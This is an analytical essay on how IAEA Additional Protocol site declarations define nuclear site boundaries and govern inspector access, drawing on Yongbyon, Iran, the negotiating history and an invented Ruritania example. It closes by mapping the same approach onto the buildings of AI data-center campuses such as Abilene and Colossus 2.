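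A state can draw the boundary of a site without the IAEA's consent, but it needs that consent to remove the site altogether. According to the IAEA, a closed-down facility keeps its site until the state declares it decommissioned for safeguards purposes and the IAEA agrees. Until then, inspectors keep the right to verify the facility's design information, which they use to check that nobody has restarted the plant.

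A closed-down location outside facilities (LOF) keeps a site only if it has hot cells, or if people there carried out work related to conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication or reprocessing. The staff's outline had used the same restriction to limit what states should report about decommissioned LOFs, and the negotiators wrote it into the definition of "site" for closed-down ones. A teaching laboratory that gives up its small stock of uranium therefore stops having a site as soon as it closes, while a laboratory with hot cells keeps its site because the shielded rooms are still there. The IAEA's 2016 guide mentions the four kinds of fuel-cycle work but not the hot cells. The guide has no legal status, so a state should follow the protocol's definition and declare a closed-down laboratory with hot cells.

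A site with several facilities continues to exist after one of them is decommissioned. If Ruritania decommissioned its research reactor, the centrifuge cascade and the fuel plant would still make up a site. If it decommissioned all three, RA-5, a radiochemistry building that contains a LOF, would remain, and Ruritania could draw a much smaller boundary around it. The hot cells in RA-16 would have to stay inside the site only if they provided an essential service to the work in RA-5, or if the staff of RA-16 used such a service.

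## Disputes over where a nuclear site ends

Governments have rarely argued with the IAEA in public about the edge of a nuclear site. The best-known dispute over buildings beside a declared plant, in North Korea, began before the Additional Protocol existed. Several later disputes in Iran look like boundary disputes on a map but concerned other rules. The applicable rule determines whether inspectors can visit a building or the IAEA can only ask what it is for.

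### Two structures at Yongbyon

Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, was the centre of North Korea's nuclear programme, with a small reactor and a plant that could separate plutonium from used fuel. North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992, and in May the government gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. According to the report, North Korea had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples in the plant, and the results suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it might have had more than it had declared.

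Radioactive waste could show which account was correct. Separating plutonium leaves liquid waste whose composition depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor and when workers processed it. The IAEA believed the two undeclared structures in the American satellite pictures held such waste.

In February 1993 Hans Blix, the Director General, asked for a special inspection of both places. He relied on paragraph 73 of INFCIRC/153, which, as Rosenthal and colleagues explain, sets no limits on which locations the IAEA may ask to see. A state that objects can ask for arbitration, but the Board can also call on the state to act without delay and can report it to the Security Council.

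North Korea argued that the two places were military and unrelated to nuclear work. It also accused the IAEA of taking sides, because the pictures came from the United States, its enemy. The IAEA held that a comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use and that a state cannot exempt a building from inspection by calling it military. On 25 February the Board, which had seen the pictures in a closed session, called on North Korea to grant access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board reported the country to the Security Council.

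The Council's Resolution 825, adopted in May, called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its agreement. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect, but did not open the two places. A 1994 deal with the United States let it delay inspection of them until contractors had built much of a new power reactor. The deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, long before construction had got that far, and the IAEA never carried out the inspection.

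The legal dispute was about special inspections and whether North Korea's initial report was complete. The site boundary was not at issue, because North Korea had no duty to describe a site. Under the Additional Protocol, the same facts would have raised the question of the boundary, since a site must include co-located waste installations. But this rule would not have settled the question, because the IAEA would have had to know that the structures held waste, which North Korea denied.

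### Asking about a place outside the line

Article 2.b.(ii) of the protocol deals with this problem by letting the IAEA name a location outside a site that it "considers might be functionally related to the activities of that site". The state must then make every reasonable effort to describe in general terms what happens there and identify who does it. The IAEA does not have to show that the building provides an essential service. At Yongbyon, it could have requested this information on the suspicion that the structures held waste from the plutonium plant.

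The IAEA's 2004 guidelines include a form for a state's reply to an IAEA request. The state lists each activity on its own line, with the type and approximate size of the buildings, and notes whether the operator is private or belongs to the government. The protocol requires a timely answer but sets no deadline. In each request, the IAEA indicates how urgent the matter is and proposes a time for consultations.

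Ruritania, the invented country in the guidelines, replied on 28 April 2002 to a request dated 25 March. It described three places:

- ARGO Precision Machining, a private company 2.4 kilometres south of the research centre, makes computer-controlled machine tools in a building of about 600 square metres. Ruritania warned that it would have to cover some proprietary equipment if inspectors came.
- Ruritania Railways, which the state owns, stores heavy-duty rail transport casks in two sheet-metal warehouses, also 2.4 kilometres south of the centre.
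- Prestige Metal Fabricators, a private company 7.8 kilometres south of the power station, makes corrosion-resistant steel vessels for the chemical industry.

The guidelines do not explain why the IAEA asks, but an analyst could find possible reasons. A company with precision machinery might supply the research centre's centrifuge workshop, and a plant that dissolves used fuel in acid needs corrosion-resistant vessels.

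The warehouses are the hardest of the three to place. Cask storage belongs to a site only if it is co-located with the facility. If the railway's casks carry the centre's used fuel, the warehouses serve the site from 2.4 kilometres away, and neither the protocol nor the guidelines settle whether that is close enough to count as co-located. Ruritania does not state whose casks they are, so the IAEA would need to ask a second question before it could argue about the distance.

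The state's reply does not itself change the site boundary. According to the IAEA, the state can make any necessary change in its next site declaration, which may be a year away. If the state changes nothing, the IAEA can still use the reply to plan a visit. The state has to provide this information only when the IAEA asks for it, so it need not report that a new tenant has moved into the machine-tool factory. The three buildings that Ruritania sold and left out of its research centre would be natural subjects for a request.

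A state can therefore gain by drawing its boundary tightly, even if the IAEA later asks about everything it left out. The state must describe any building inside the boundary, but only has to make every reasonable effort to describe one outside. The IAEA can also choose buildings on a site to visit simply to confirm that nobody is doing undeclared work there. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the agency may seek access to a factory outside the site only to resolve a question about the state's information or an inconsistency in it.

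### What Argentina and Egypt wanted

The idea behind Article 2.b.(ii) was in the IAEA staff's earliest draft, a 1996 outline. The staff wrote that if the IAEA had information suggesting that installations outside the declared boundary were functionally related to the nuclear work inside it, or to the infrastructure supporting that work, it would consult the state and then ask for a description.

After Committee 24's first meetings in July 1996, Argentina and Egypt each proposed that the duty should take account of, or be subject to, the state's constitutional obligations. The chairman's October 1996 draft kept the substance of the staff's text. Rosenthal and colleagues report that nobody raised the issue in relation to this article at the January and April 1997 meetings. The two proposals seem to have failed without a recorded debate on the article itself.

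The committee argued at length about constitutions under other articles. Governments were used to regulating nuclear plants closely, but the protocol would also affect private laboratories and factories that had no nuclear material. Germany pointed out that rules such as those on industrial safety did not always give a government the authority to obtain the information the IAEA wanted. Belgium proposed that states should supply information subject to their national laws. The staff objected that this would leave each state free to pass laws that neutralised the protocol. They also reminded the committee that a state must bring its law into line with an agreement it joins, and cannot use that law to excuse a breach.

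Spain accepted that international law prevails over national law, but argued that parts of the draft conflicted with constitutional rules on private property. It wanted strict duties for installations under state control and a duty of best efforts for the rest. The committee's final text makes a similar division. It imposes a firm duty for buildings on a site and requires "every reasonable effort" in other cases, such as private enrichment research and places near a site.

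Delegates disagreed about how strong an obligation the phrase "every reasonable effort" created. Canada thought it made any mention of constitutions unnecessary, while Mexico feared that it was imprecise and would create loopholes. The United Kingdom wanted the committee to record that the phrase represented a serious obligation, and the chairman agreed. Most of this discussion concerned private research and visits to places without nuclear material, but the chairman wanted the phrase used consistently throughout the protocol. So a state that answers a request under Article 2.b.(ii) by reporting that the owner does not want to provide information has probably not met its duty.

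Egypt also proposed a preamble paragraph that referred to existing constitutional obligations and "the demands of sovereignty". In January 1997, Algeria, Chile, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Syria supported the paragraph. Seventeen states wanted to delete it, arguing that the text already took full account of constitutions and that a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts a treaty and waives some of its rights. The chairman concluded that the meeting wanted the paragraph removed.

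By March 2009, six NPT states without nuclear weapons had more than one nuclear facility but had not adopted a protocol, according to Rosenthal and colleagues: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. During the negotiations, four of the six had asked for constitutional or sovereignty wording that was left out. Their objection was evidently more than a drafting point, but this does not prove that the omission kept them from adopting a protocol, since each had other reasons for caution.

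Historians of these talks depend heavily on the account by Rosenthal and colleagues. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on a legal blog, praised the account as credible on a related question, the extent of the IAEA's authority under INFCIRC/153, because it carefully considered statements from a wide range of states. The account has less evidence to draw on for Article 2.b.(ii), because few delegates spoke about the issue.

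### Iran

Iran signed an additional protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006 without ratifying it. It provisionally applied the protocol again from January 2016 to February 2021 as part of its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. Between those two periods, and since the second ended, it has had no duty under the protocol to describe a site.

Two of Iran's best-known disputes with the IAEA were not about site boundaries. At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, the IAEA suspected that Iran had carried out explosives tests relevant to a nuclear weapon. Iran let inspectors into some buildings in 2005 but refused access to another part of the complex in 2012. Parchin had no declared nuclear facility, so it had no site boundary to dispute. In early 2020 Iran refused IAEA requests to visit two other places. The IAEA had made the requests under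 a rule that lets it ask to take samples anywhere in a country. Iran replied that the requests had no proper legal basis and that the IAEA was relying on material from hostile intelligence services. In June the IAEA's Board called on Iran to cooperate, and in August Iran agreed to the visits.

Committee 24 had foreseen arguments about whether the IAEA's reasons for seeking access were good enough. Brazil proposed that an inconsistency should have to be "significant" before the IAEA could seek it. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the committee did not accept this because states could then have challenged a request by claiming the inconsistency was minor. The committee let IAEA staff decide whether a question existed, after consulting the state as far as practical.

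A heavy water plant near Arak, Iran, comes closer to a boundary dispute. Some reactors use heavy water to slow neutrons, and the plant stands next to a reactor that Iran was building. Heavy water is not nuclear material, so a comprehensive agreement does not cover a plant that produces it. Under the protocol, a state must report heavy water production and must include the associated buildings in the site if they are co-located with a facility. Iran maintained that, without a protocol in force, it did not have to admit inspectors to the plant. The IAEA cited Board and Security Council resolutions that called on Iran to cooperate. After a visit in August 2011, inspectors did not enter the plant again until December 2013, under a new cooperation agreement. The dispute was about whether Iran was bound by the protocol's wider rules, which would clearly have covered the plant.

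After an explosion destroyed a centrifuge assembly building at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in July 2020, Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. In April 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told reporters that the agency had asked Iran what the tunnels near the plant were for, and that Iran had replied that it was none of the agency's business.

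The rule at issue, modified Code 3.1, came from the IAEA Board's 1992 change on design information. It requires states to report a new facility as soon as they decide to build it. Iran had accepted the rule but stopped applying it in February 2021. The IAEA held that a state could not suspend it unilaterally. In June 2025 Iran announced another enrichment plant, which the IAEA understood to be at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but could not, because Israel began its attacks on Iran that day.

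If Iran had still been applying the protocol, the IAEA could have asked about the Natanz tunnels under Article 2.b.(ii) as a place that might support the declared plant. Iran could have answered, perhaps truthfully, that the tunnels were unfinished and empty. The IAEA would have learned more from design information, which covers what a state intends to put in a facility.

### Research campuses with private tenants

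There seems to be no published account of the IAEA contesting the boundary of a site in Europe, Japan or Australia where nuclear laboratories share land with universities or companies, though boundary disputes ought to be most common at such sites. The former nuclear research centre at Karlsruhe in Germany merged with the city's university in 2009, and a European Commission laboratory on the same campus works with plutonium. Silex Systems, a private company that develops laser enrichment, has its laboratories at Lucas Heights, near Sydney, on the campus of Australia's national nuclear research organisation. Japan also has research reactors at universities.

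The lack of publicly reported disagreements is weak evidence that none have occurred. States do not normally publish their site declarations, and the protocol requires the IAEA to protect confidential information. The IAEA encourages states to contact it informally if they are unsure what to declare, and it routinely asks for clarifications afterwards. It can therefore question a doubtful boundary privately.

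The guidelines partly reflect such exchanges. From mid-2002, the staff compiled states' comments and problems article by article, and in October 2003 they discussed a revised text with national authorities in London. The advice on universities, former research centres and odd-looking boundaries appears in that revision. The staff probably took at least some of these examples from real declarations, although the guidelines name no countries.

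Under the guidelines, co-located enrichment research at Lucas Heights fairly clearly belongs to the site, no matter who owns the building or pays for the work. Tenants who do other work and share only the gate and the canteen would be harder to classify, because the state would have to decide whether they use any essential service.

In the European Union, Euratom and a member state may settle a disagreement over a site boundary before the IAEA sees a map, because the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (1999) makes them both responsible for providing the site declaration. For example, Euratom officials can question a boundary that leaves out a workshop without involving the IAEA.

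### Who should draw the line

Sovereignty is the weakest argument for letting a state draw its own site boundary, because a government that can agree to inspections can also agree to let inspectors approve a map. Sovereignty helps explain why many governments would refuse, but it does not show that refusing would be justified.

The state's local knowledge is a better reason to let it draw the boundary. A state can find out which tenants use the hot cells and where the waste goes, while an inspector with a satellite picture sees only roofs and roads. In 1993 the IAEA depended on another government's pictures even to locate the two structures at Yongbyon. If its staff had to draw every boundary, they would often have to guess, and a cautious official would draw it too wide. The owners of shops and farms near a reactor would then face inspections for no good reason. The staff would also have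 to study hundreds of hospitals and teaching laboratories where the boundary hardly matters.

Another argument for letting a state draw its own site boundary is that the state is then responsible for it. The boundary is the state's claim about its buildings, and the state has to answer for that claim if inspectors find a hidden laboratory just beyond the fence. If the IAEA had approved the map, the state could reply that the inspectors had accepted it.

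A state has a motive to draw the boundary wrongly in the cases that matter most. A government that is hiding a waste store will leave it outside the boundary, and the IAEA can request information under Article 2.b.(ii) only if it already suspects the place. The request also shows the government where the IAEA is looking, and the government may empty the building before a visit. The staff's 1996 draft would have required the IAEA's agreement to the boundary, so the state would have had to justify an odd exclusion before the IAEA had any particular suspicion.

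If the IAEA had been able to veto a site map, it would have had to choose, while the map was in dispute, between accepting a bad boundary and going without the list of buildings. A veto would also have done little at Yongbyon, where the IAEA already had a clear legal right to ask for access and North Korea still refused.

It seems better to let the state draw the site boundary, provided that inspectors can ask about and visit places outside it. An agreement could tighten the present rules without giving the IAEA a veto. The IAEA now only recommends that a state explain why it has left out a building. The agreement could require this explanation, and could also require the state to extend the site promptly once both sides accept that an outside building provides an essential service.

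If the IAEA and a state cannot agree on where a site ends, special inspections remain available. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the Additional Protocol does not replace the provisions for them. The IAEA could demand access to a building that the state insists is outside the site, and a refusal would go to the Board, as North Korea's did in 1993.

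## How a site declaration leads to inspector access

The site boundary determines how much the IAEA has to explain before its inspectors may enter a building. They need no particular suspicion to enter one inside the boundary, but elsewhere they usually need a specific question about the state's declarations. A state that cannot let them in outside the boundary may offer an alternative. The protocol calls the inspectors' visits complementary access. Hirsch (2004), in *The IAEA Additional Protocol*, explains that the drafters wanted a less confrontational term than "special inspection".

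### Three kinds of place

Article 5 lists where inspectors may go, Article 4 sets the conditions for access, and Article 6 lists what they may do there. The table combines the three.

| | Any place on a site (5.a) | Other declared locations (5.b) | Places the IAEA names (5.c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A workshop inside the boundary | A centrifuge factory in another town | A warehouse that appears in no declaration |
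| Reason for access | To assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities | To resolve a question about the state's declarations, or an inconsistency in them | The same as for 5.b |
| If the state cannot give access | The text offers no alternative | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay | The same, including at adjacent locations |
| Minimum notice | 24 hours, or two hours or less during another visit to the site | 24 hours | 24 hours |
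| Activities | Looking, environmental sampling, measuring radiation, applying seals | Looking, environmental sampling, measuring radiation, examining production and shipping records | Environmental sampling; if that leaves the question open, looking and measuring radiation |

Article 5.a also covers decommissioned facilities and some declared places away from sites, such as uranium mines and stores of exempted nuclear material.

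The IAEA's invented country, Ruritania, has buildings in all three columns. Rotating Machines Inc. makes centrifuges in RA-18, inside the boundary of the research centre, so the IAEA can ask to visit the workshop even if it suspects nothing. If the company rented a hall in the nearest town instead, the IAEA would need a question to resolve before it could ask to visit. The machine-tool company ARGO falls under Article 5.b because Ruritania described it in reply to an IAEA request. Ruritania left buildings B-1 to B-3 outside the site and has not formally declared them. Unless the IAEA formally asks about them, Article 5.c applies, and inspectors may at first only collect samples.

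Inspectors have weaker rights to records on a site than at a factory elsewhere. Article 6 lets them examine production and shipping records at a factory under Article 5.b, but does not mention records for site buildings. If Rotating Machines were in town, inspectors with a question could ask to see its shipping papers. In RA-18 they can look at the machines and take samples, but would have to ask Ruritania for clarification to learn how many centrifuges had left the building. Inspectors already get the operating records of the reactor and the fuel plant under ordinary safeguards, so the gap mainly affects the workshops and tenants around them.

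Article 6 also permits "other objective measures" at sites if they are technically feasible, the Board has agreed to them and the IAEA has consulted the state, whose consent is not required. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Board has agreed to a technique once it has reviewed it without objection.

### Choosing which buildings to visit

Article 4 lets the IAEA visit site buildings "on a selective basis" and forbids it to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The ban reflects complaints about ordinary safeguards. Under a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA has to reach a technical conclusion, usually every year, about each area in which a state accounts for its nuclear material, and some states, and maybe most, thought that it sometimes did this by rote. The IAEA's staff said they did not intend to treat the new declarations this way, since most of the information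 would be descriptive. The IAEA would therefore not work through the 26 entries for Ruritania's research centre every year.

Germany suggested random sampling as an example of selective checking, but the United States objected that the two were contradictory. The final text does not mention random sampling. Inspectors can therefore visit hot cells more often than cafeterias, although a state can never rule out a request to see a cafeteria.

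Delegates argued longer over whether inspectors should need a specific question to resolve before visiting a site. Japan, Brazil, Egypt, Argentina, Belgium and Cuba wanted to limit complementary access to resolving questions or inconsistencies. Australia, Sweden, Greece and others replied that the IAEA also had to confirm that a state's declared programme made sense as a whole. The United States argued that the IAEA needed largely unrestricted access at nuclear sites so it could make sure nobody was using the buildings for covert work.

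In October 1996 the chairman proposed the compromise now in Article 4. Where a state has declared nuclear material, inspectors may visit to check for undeclared work. Elsewhere, they may visit only to resolve a question or an inconsistency. At Tuwaitha, the IAEA's information gave it little reason to question the buildings beside the reactors, so a rule that required a question first might have kept inspectors out of them.

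### Notice

Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a site for an inspection or to check design information, they can ask for access to another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

The staff's first drafts required no notice in the second case. In one of their examples, an inspector in a control room asks what is behind a door and should not have to wait a day to find out. The staff accepted that an adjacent building not in daily use might call for some notice. Several governments wanted much longer notice. Algeria proposed 36 hours for every location, and Egypt and Syria proposed at least 48. Argentina warned that gaining access to private property might take more than a day.

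Two facts helped the shorter period prevail. The United States pointed out that comprehensive agreements already allowed unannounced inspections, for which the IAEA in practice gave two hours' notice. The staff also reported that inspectors in field trials had asked for very short-notice access to places on a site 35 times and got in within 15 minutes 34 times. Because the trials depended on cooperative states, they show that a willing operator can provide access quickly, but they are weak evidence of how a government with something to hide would respond.

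The protocol does not define exceptional circumstances. Japan understood them to mean a "hot pursuit" or a clear and present danger like the one in Iraq. The staff found "hot pursuit" too dramatic and wanted the term to cover cases where an inspector simply saw something he or she did not understand. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the IAEA alone decides when circumstances are exceptional. Neither the text nor the record states what notice applies if inspectors arrive for an unannounced inspection and then ask to see another building, but Rosenthal and colleagues think the two-hour rule probably does.

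The notice must be in writing and state the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. Visits take place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. State officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. Under the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, which covers most of the European Union, the IAEA must also notify Euratom of a visit to a site, and Euratom inspectors may come along.

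A separate article requires a state to issue inspectors with multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request. Without this rule, a government could stretch the 24-hour notice period into weeks by delaying visas. A state may reject an inspector, but must do so within three months of learning that the Board has approved that person.

### Why sites have no constitutional exception

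A comprehensive safeguards agreement contains no exception for a state's constitution, mainly because it covers nuclear activities that governments already regulate closely. In most countries, people can expect less privacy the more heavily the state regulates what they do. A reactor operator expects inspectors, whereas the owner of a machine shop with no nuclear material may have a constitutional right to keep out officials who have no warrant.

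From the first draft, the staff proposed no limits on access to sites or to locations with declared nuclear material. For most other places, a state would take into account its constitutional obligations on "proprietary rights or searches and seizures". By October 1996 the staff no longer liked having such references in only some articles and preferred to have none. They suggested following the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy inspectors by other means.

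In January 1997 Germany proposed moving the constitutional wording to the opening of the article on access, where it would also have applied to sites. Belgium, Chile, Algeria and Saudi Arabia supported the proposal, while 17 other states and the staff opposed it. The chairman kept the wording as a bracketed option in his next draft, then dropped it because the committee had made progress on the preamble. The preamble requires the IAEA to respect "the rights of individuals". An individual on a nuclear site can therefore cite a general principle about how the IAEA should behave, but the state cannot use that principle to refuse entry.

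For places without nuclear material, the committee dropped the reference to constitutions but let a state that is "unable" to give access satisfy the IAEA through other means. Hirsch reads "unable" as a high standard, which a state can meet only if a visit would conflict with one of its fundamental laws, not just an ordinary statute. The protocol does not define the word, but the negotiating record supports his reading, because the committee rejected exceptions for national legislation. He also points out that under Article 5.c a state would find it hard to claim that privacy prevented visits to every neighbouring property, and samples from next door may be enough.

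The committee's reason for treating sites differently is strong for a reactor hall but weaker for a private tenant on the same site. A company that rents an office at a research centre may be no more regulated than one in town. But the state draws the boundary, so it knows in advance which owners and tenants are inside and can require them to admit inspectors, by law or as a condition of the lease. It does not know in advance which warehouse the IAEA may name later.

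Disagreements about national law continue. In June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. That September, Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that national law may create obligations domestically but not for the agency (IAEA, 2025). He was referring to Iran's comprehensive agreement, but the staff had relied on much the same principle in Committee 24.

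### Managed access

A state that has no right to refuse access still does not have to show inspectors everything in a building. Under Article 7, it can ask for managed access to keep proliferation-sensitive information from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information. The IAEA's 2016 guide gives the example of a route through a building that avoids dangerous areas but still lets inspectors understand what the building is for. Hirsch mentions covering equipment and switching off computers and other devices that display data.

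The committee rejected a German proposal to let states protect any information they had classified. Germany wanted this partly to protect centrifuge designs, which it had kept secret since the late 1950s under an agreement with the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. The Netherlands objected that a state could classify whatever it wanted. A broader exception for national security also failed. Germany instead accepted an exception for "proliferation sensitive information", which covers centrifuge designs but not every government secret.

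Article 7 does not allow managed access to prevent the IAEA from doing what is necessary to provide credible assurance that a place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The IAEA decides which activities are necessary, although the state decides which information is commercially sensitive. The text does not make the IAEA's authority clear, but the negotiating record does. When Greece proposed adding that the IAEA would judge what was necessary, the chairman replied that this was already generally understood. A state could still dispute it during a visit, when the IAEA would have little time to consult the record.

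A state may flag a building in advance in its declaration, as Ruritania did for RA-18. During the negotiations, South Africa called advance notice impractical because a state could hardly keep it up to date for every location. The staff answered that states had used the procedure easily in the field trials and that it had helped avoid surprises. The committee made advance notice optional. In its 2004 guidelines, the IAEA asks states to identify such places as far as practical. If a site building needs permanent controls, the IAEA also asks the state to propose arrangements as soon as possible, so that IAEA staff can compare them with what inspectors need to do.

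A state must declare the same information about a building whether or not it flags it, and it can still ask for managed access to an unflagged building later. Ruritania therefore lost no rights when its 2002 update left out the remark about RA-18. But Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the record about how the two sides should agree on arrangements within two hours. Without an advance plan, an operator might have to choose quickly between exposing a secret and appearing to obstruct inspectors.

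The United States, which has nuclear weapons, negotiated much wider protection. Its protocol excludes access to activities of direct national security significance and to associated locations and information. Hirsch describes a 2002 letter to the IAEA in which the United States claimed the sole right to invoke this exclusion and said it would make "full and repeated use" of it and of managed access. States without nuclear weapons have no such clause. Any arrangement in which inspectors visited sensitive sites in both kinds of state would have to settle which rule applied.

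### From a satellite image to a finding

IAEA staff compare a declaration with earlier declarations and with other information such as reports of purchases, sampling results and satellite images. In 1996 South Korea proposed a limit on sampling visits to places that were not part of a site and had no declared nuclear material. Under the proposal, the IAEA could request such a visit only when questions arose from the state's own information and earlier visits. The staff objected that this would exclude open sources, and no other state supported the proposal, so a commercial satellite image can be enough to start an enquiry.

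The guidelines' Ruritania example ends before any inspection, so the events below are invented. Suppose that in June 2002 an analyst lays the map of the research centre over two satellite images, taken in November 2001 and May 2002. Both images show a roof of about 600 square metres next to the hot cells in RA-16. The roof is missing from the map, which describes the site on 1 October 2001, and from the first update, which covers the rest of 2001.

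Because the roof was there in November, the building should have been in the update. If the roof had first appeared in February 2002, Ruritania would not have had to declare the building until May 2003, and the analyst would have found only ordinary new construction. The analyst also checks Ruritania's ten-year plan and its declarations on research and manufacturing, and finds nothing that explains the building.

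The IAEA asks Ruritania for clarification under Article 2.c. The protocol sets no deadline for a reply, but under the 2016 guide a state should be able to reply within 30 days. Ruritania replies that the building stores empty shipping containers and that the site representative left it out by mistake. It adds the building to the declaration as RA-20.

A month could give a state time to hide something. Article 4.d requires the IAEA to let the state explain a question or inconsistency before requesting access, unless the delay would undermine the purpose of the visit. Even if it visits first, the IAEA may not draw conclusions until the state has had a chance to explain. Because RA-20 is on a site, the IAEA could also have requested a visit as part of its selective checks, without raising the inconsistency. It might prefer to ask first when a clerical error is the most likely explanation, and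 to visit first when the building is next to hot cells.

In August, inspectors come to the centre for a routine inspection of the fuel plant. They hand their hosts a written notice for RA-20, which starts the two-hour notice period. The stated reason is to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities, and the listed activities are visual observation, environmental sampling and radiation measurement. Ruritania asks for managed access because the shortest way in passes a private company's radioisotope production line, and the two sides agree to use another door.

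Inside, the inspectors look for anything that a container store does not need, such as thick shielding, special drains, strong ventilation or a large power supply. They measure radiation and wipe surfaces with cloths, which can pick up particles too small to see. Staff could empty a cupboard in two hours, but removing shielding or every trace of uranium would be much harder.

A laboratory then analyses the cloths. The IAEA must tell Ruritania within 60 days what it did, and must report the results on any question it raised within 30 days of establishing them. Ruritania cannot send its own representative to follow the analysis. Brazil asked for this right, but the staff doubted it was feasible and the proposal lapsed.

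If the cloths carry only traces that match declared work in RA-16, the corrected declaration can stand. Plutonium that no declared activity explains would raise a new question for the IAEA, but it would not prove that anyone had worked with plutonium in RA-20, because the particles might have come from the neighbouring hot cells on somebody's shoes. Inspectors would probably sample nearby buildings and ask about their history. Ruritania could not offer an alternative to opening RA-20, and if it refused access entirely, the IAEA could take the refusal to its Board.

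Images are much less useful when inspectors cannot follow them up. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, which the agency linked to highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). A few days earlier, Iran had written that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" after the attacks on the country. An analyst could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

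### Figures and published cases

On 30 June 2025, 144 states had additional protocols in force, according to an IAEA report to its General Conference. Of these, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements. The other six included the five states that the NPT recognises as having nuclear weapons.

The protocol's main gap is that some states have not accepted it. At the end of 2024, 47 states without nuclear weapons had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force but no protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

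The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to an IAEA summary. This total also includes routine inspections and design information checks, so it is only an upper limit on the number of complementary accesses.

More is known about the conclusions that the visits inform. A table by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, summarises the IAEA's findings for 2024 on 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them, which requires finding no sign of undeclared material or work. It was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared activity in another 61, and it drew no conclusion for one. Having a protocol in force therefore does not guarantee the first conclusion.

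Published accounts of visits to ordinary site buildings are scarce. The best-known complementary accesses took place in Iran in 2019 and 2020, at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. Iran at first refused access to two of these places. None of the three was a declared location, so Article 5.c applied. Inspectors found man-made uranium particles at all of them. According to the IAEA, its Director General told the Board in 2025 that the agency had been seeking explanations from Iran ever since.

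## What stands on an AI data-center campus

A declaration modelled on the nuclear one would list an AI campus building by building. The main buildings are the data halls, which hold accelerators (chips specialised for AI work). Around them stand substations, generators and cooling plant. Inspectors who could enter the halls might count the chips, but anyone outside has to estimate the number from the electricity going in and the heat coming out.

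### Abilene and Colossus 2

OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is an orderly example, with eight buildings of equal capacity. Crusoe, an infrastructure company, built them, Oracle owns the chips inside, and OpenAI uses the chips. In *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the research group Epoch AI dates the construction from satellite images, filings and company statements. Crews began clearing land in May 2024, and Building 1 was running by late September 2025. By 10 September 2026 Oracle had delivered six buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started running around 1 November. Each building has about 103 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electricity that the computers draw, so the campus has 824 MW.

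The same land holds a 200 MW substation, a 1,000 MW substation, a gas power plant, and rows of chillers beside the halls to cool them. Offices can share a building with data halls. A Texas construction filing for Building 2 lists four data hall spaces and an administrative office.

Colossus 2 is much more spread out. xAI, an AI company that now belongs to SpaceX, assembled it largely from existing properties. According to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, these include a building of about a million square feet in Memphis, Tennessee, and a former warehouse of about 810,000 square feet across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The electricity comes over medium-voltage lines from the site of an old power plant, also in Southaven. In mid-May 2026 Colossus 2 had about 59 gas turbines, with a combined output of about 1,300 MW, and no grid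 supply. The older Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory elsewhere in Memphis, has both its own turbines and a grid supply.

Reusing buildings saves a lot of time. In its *S-1/A*, a filing for its planned share sale, SpaceX reports that it brought the first Colossus 2 cluster online in 91 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data center on open land. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates land clearing to February 2025 and the first cluster's readiness to October, so SpaceX presumably counted from a later start. Even in eight months, a cluster could be built between two annual declarations like those made for nuclear sites.

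### What an outsider can learn from each part

| Part | What it does | What an outsider can estimate | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Houses the racks | Floor area and opening date | Type and number of chips, users, workload |
| Substation and switchyard | Lower the grid voltage and route power to the buildings | A ceiling on grid power | Spare capacity and each hall's share |
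| Gas turbines and batteries | Generate power; cover gaps and sudden swings in load | Maximum output, from the models and their number | Which turbines are running and which are spares |
| Backup generators | Take over if the main supply fails | Sometimes the campus's peak demand | Load without backup |
| Cooling plant | Removes heat from the halls | IT power, within a range | Spare units; any cooling inside the building |
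| Water treatment | Prepares water for cooling | Roughly how much heat leaves by evaporation | Heat that leaves through dry coolers |
| Network building | Joins the halls to each other and to outside fibre | Whether the campus could work with others | The traffic |
| Warehouse | Stores racks and spare parts | Size, deliveries and new power lines | Whether part of it has become a data hall |
| Offices | House operators and security staff | Very little | Who gives the instructions |
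| Temporary structures | Shelter equipment, or computers in a hurry | New capacity, if cooling stands beside them | The contents |
| Hall under construction | Nothing yet | Future capacity and a likely opening date | Whether the plan will change |

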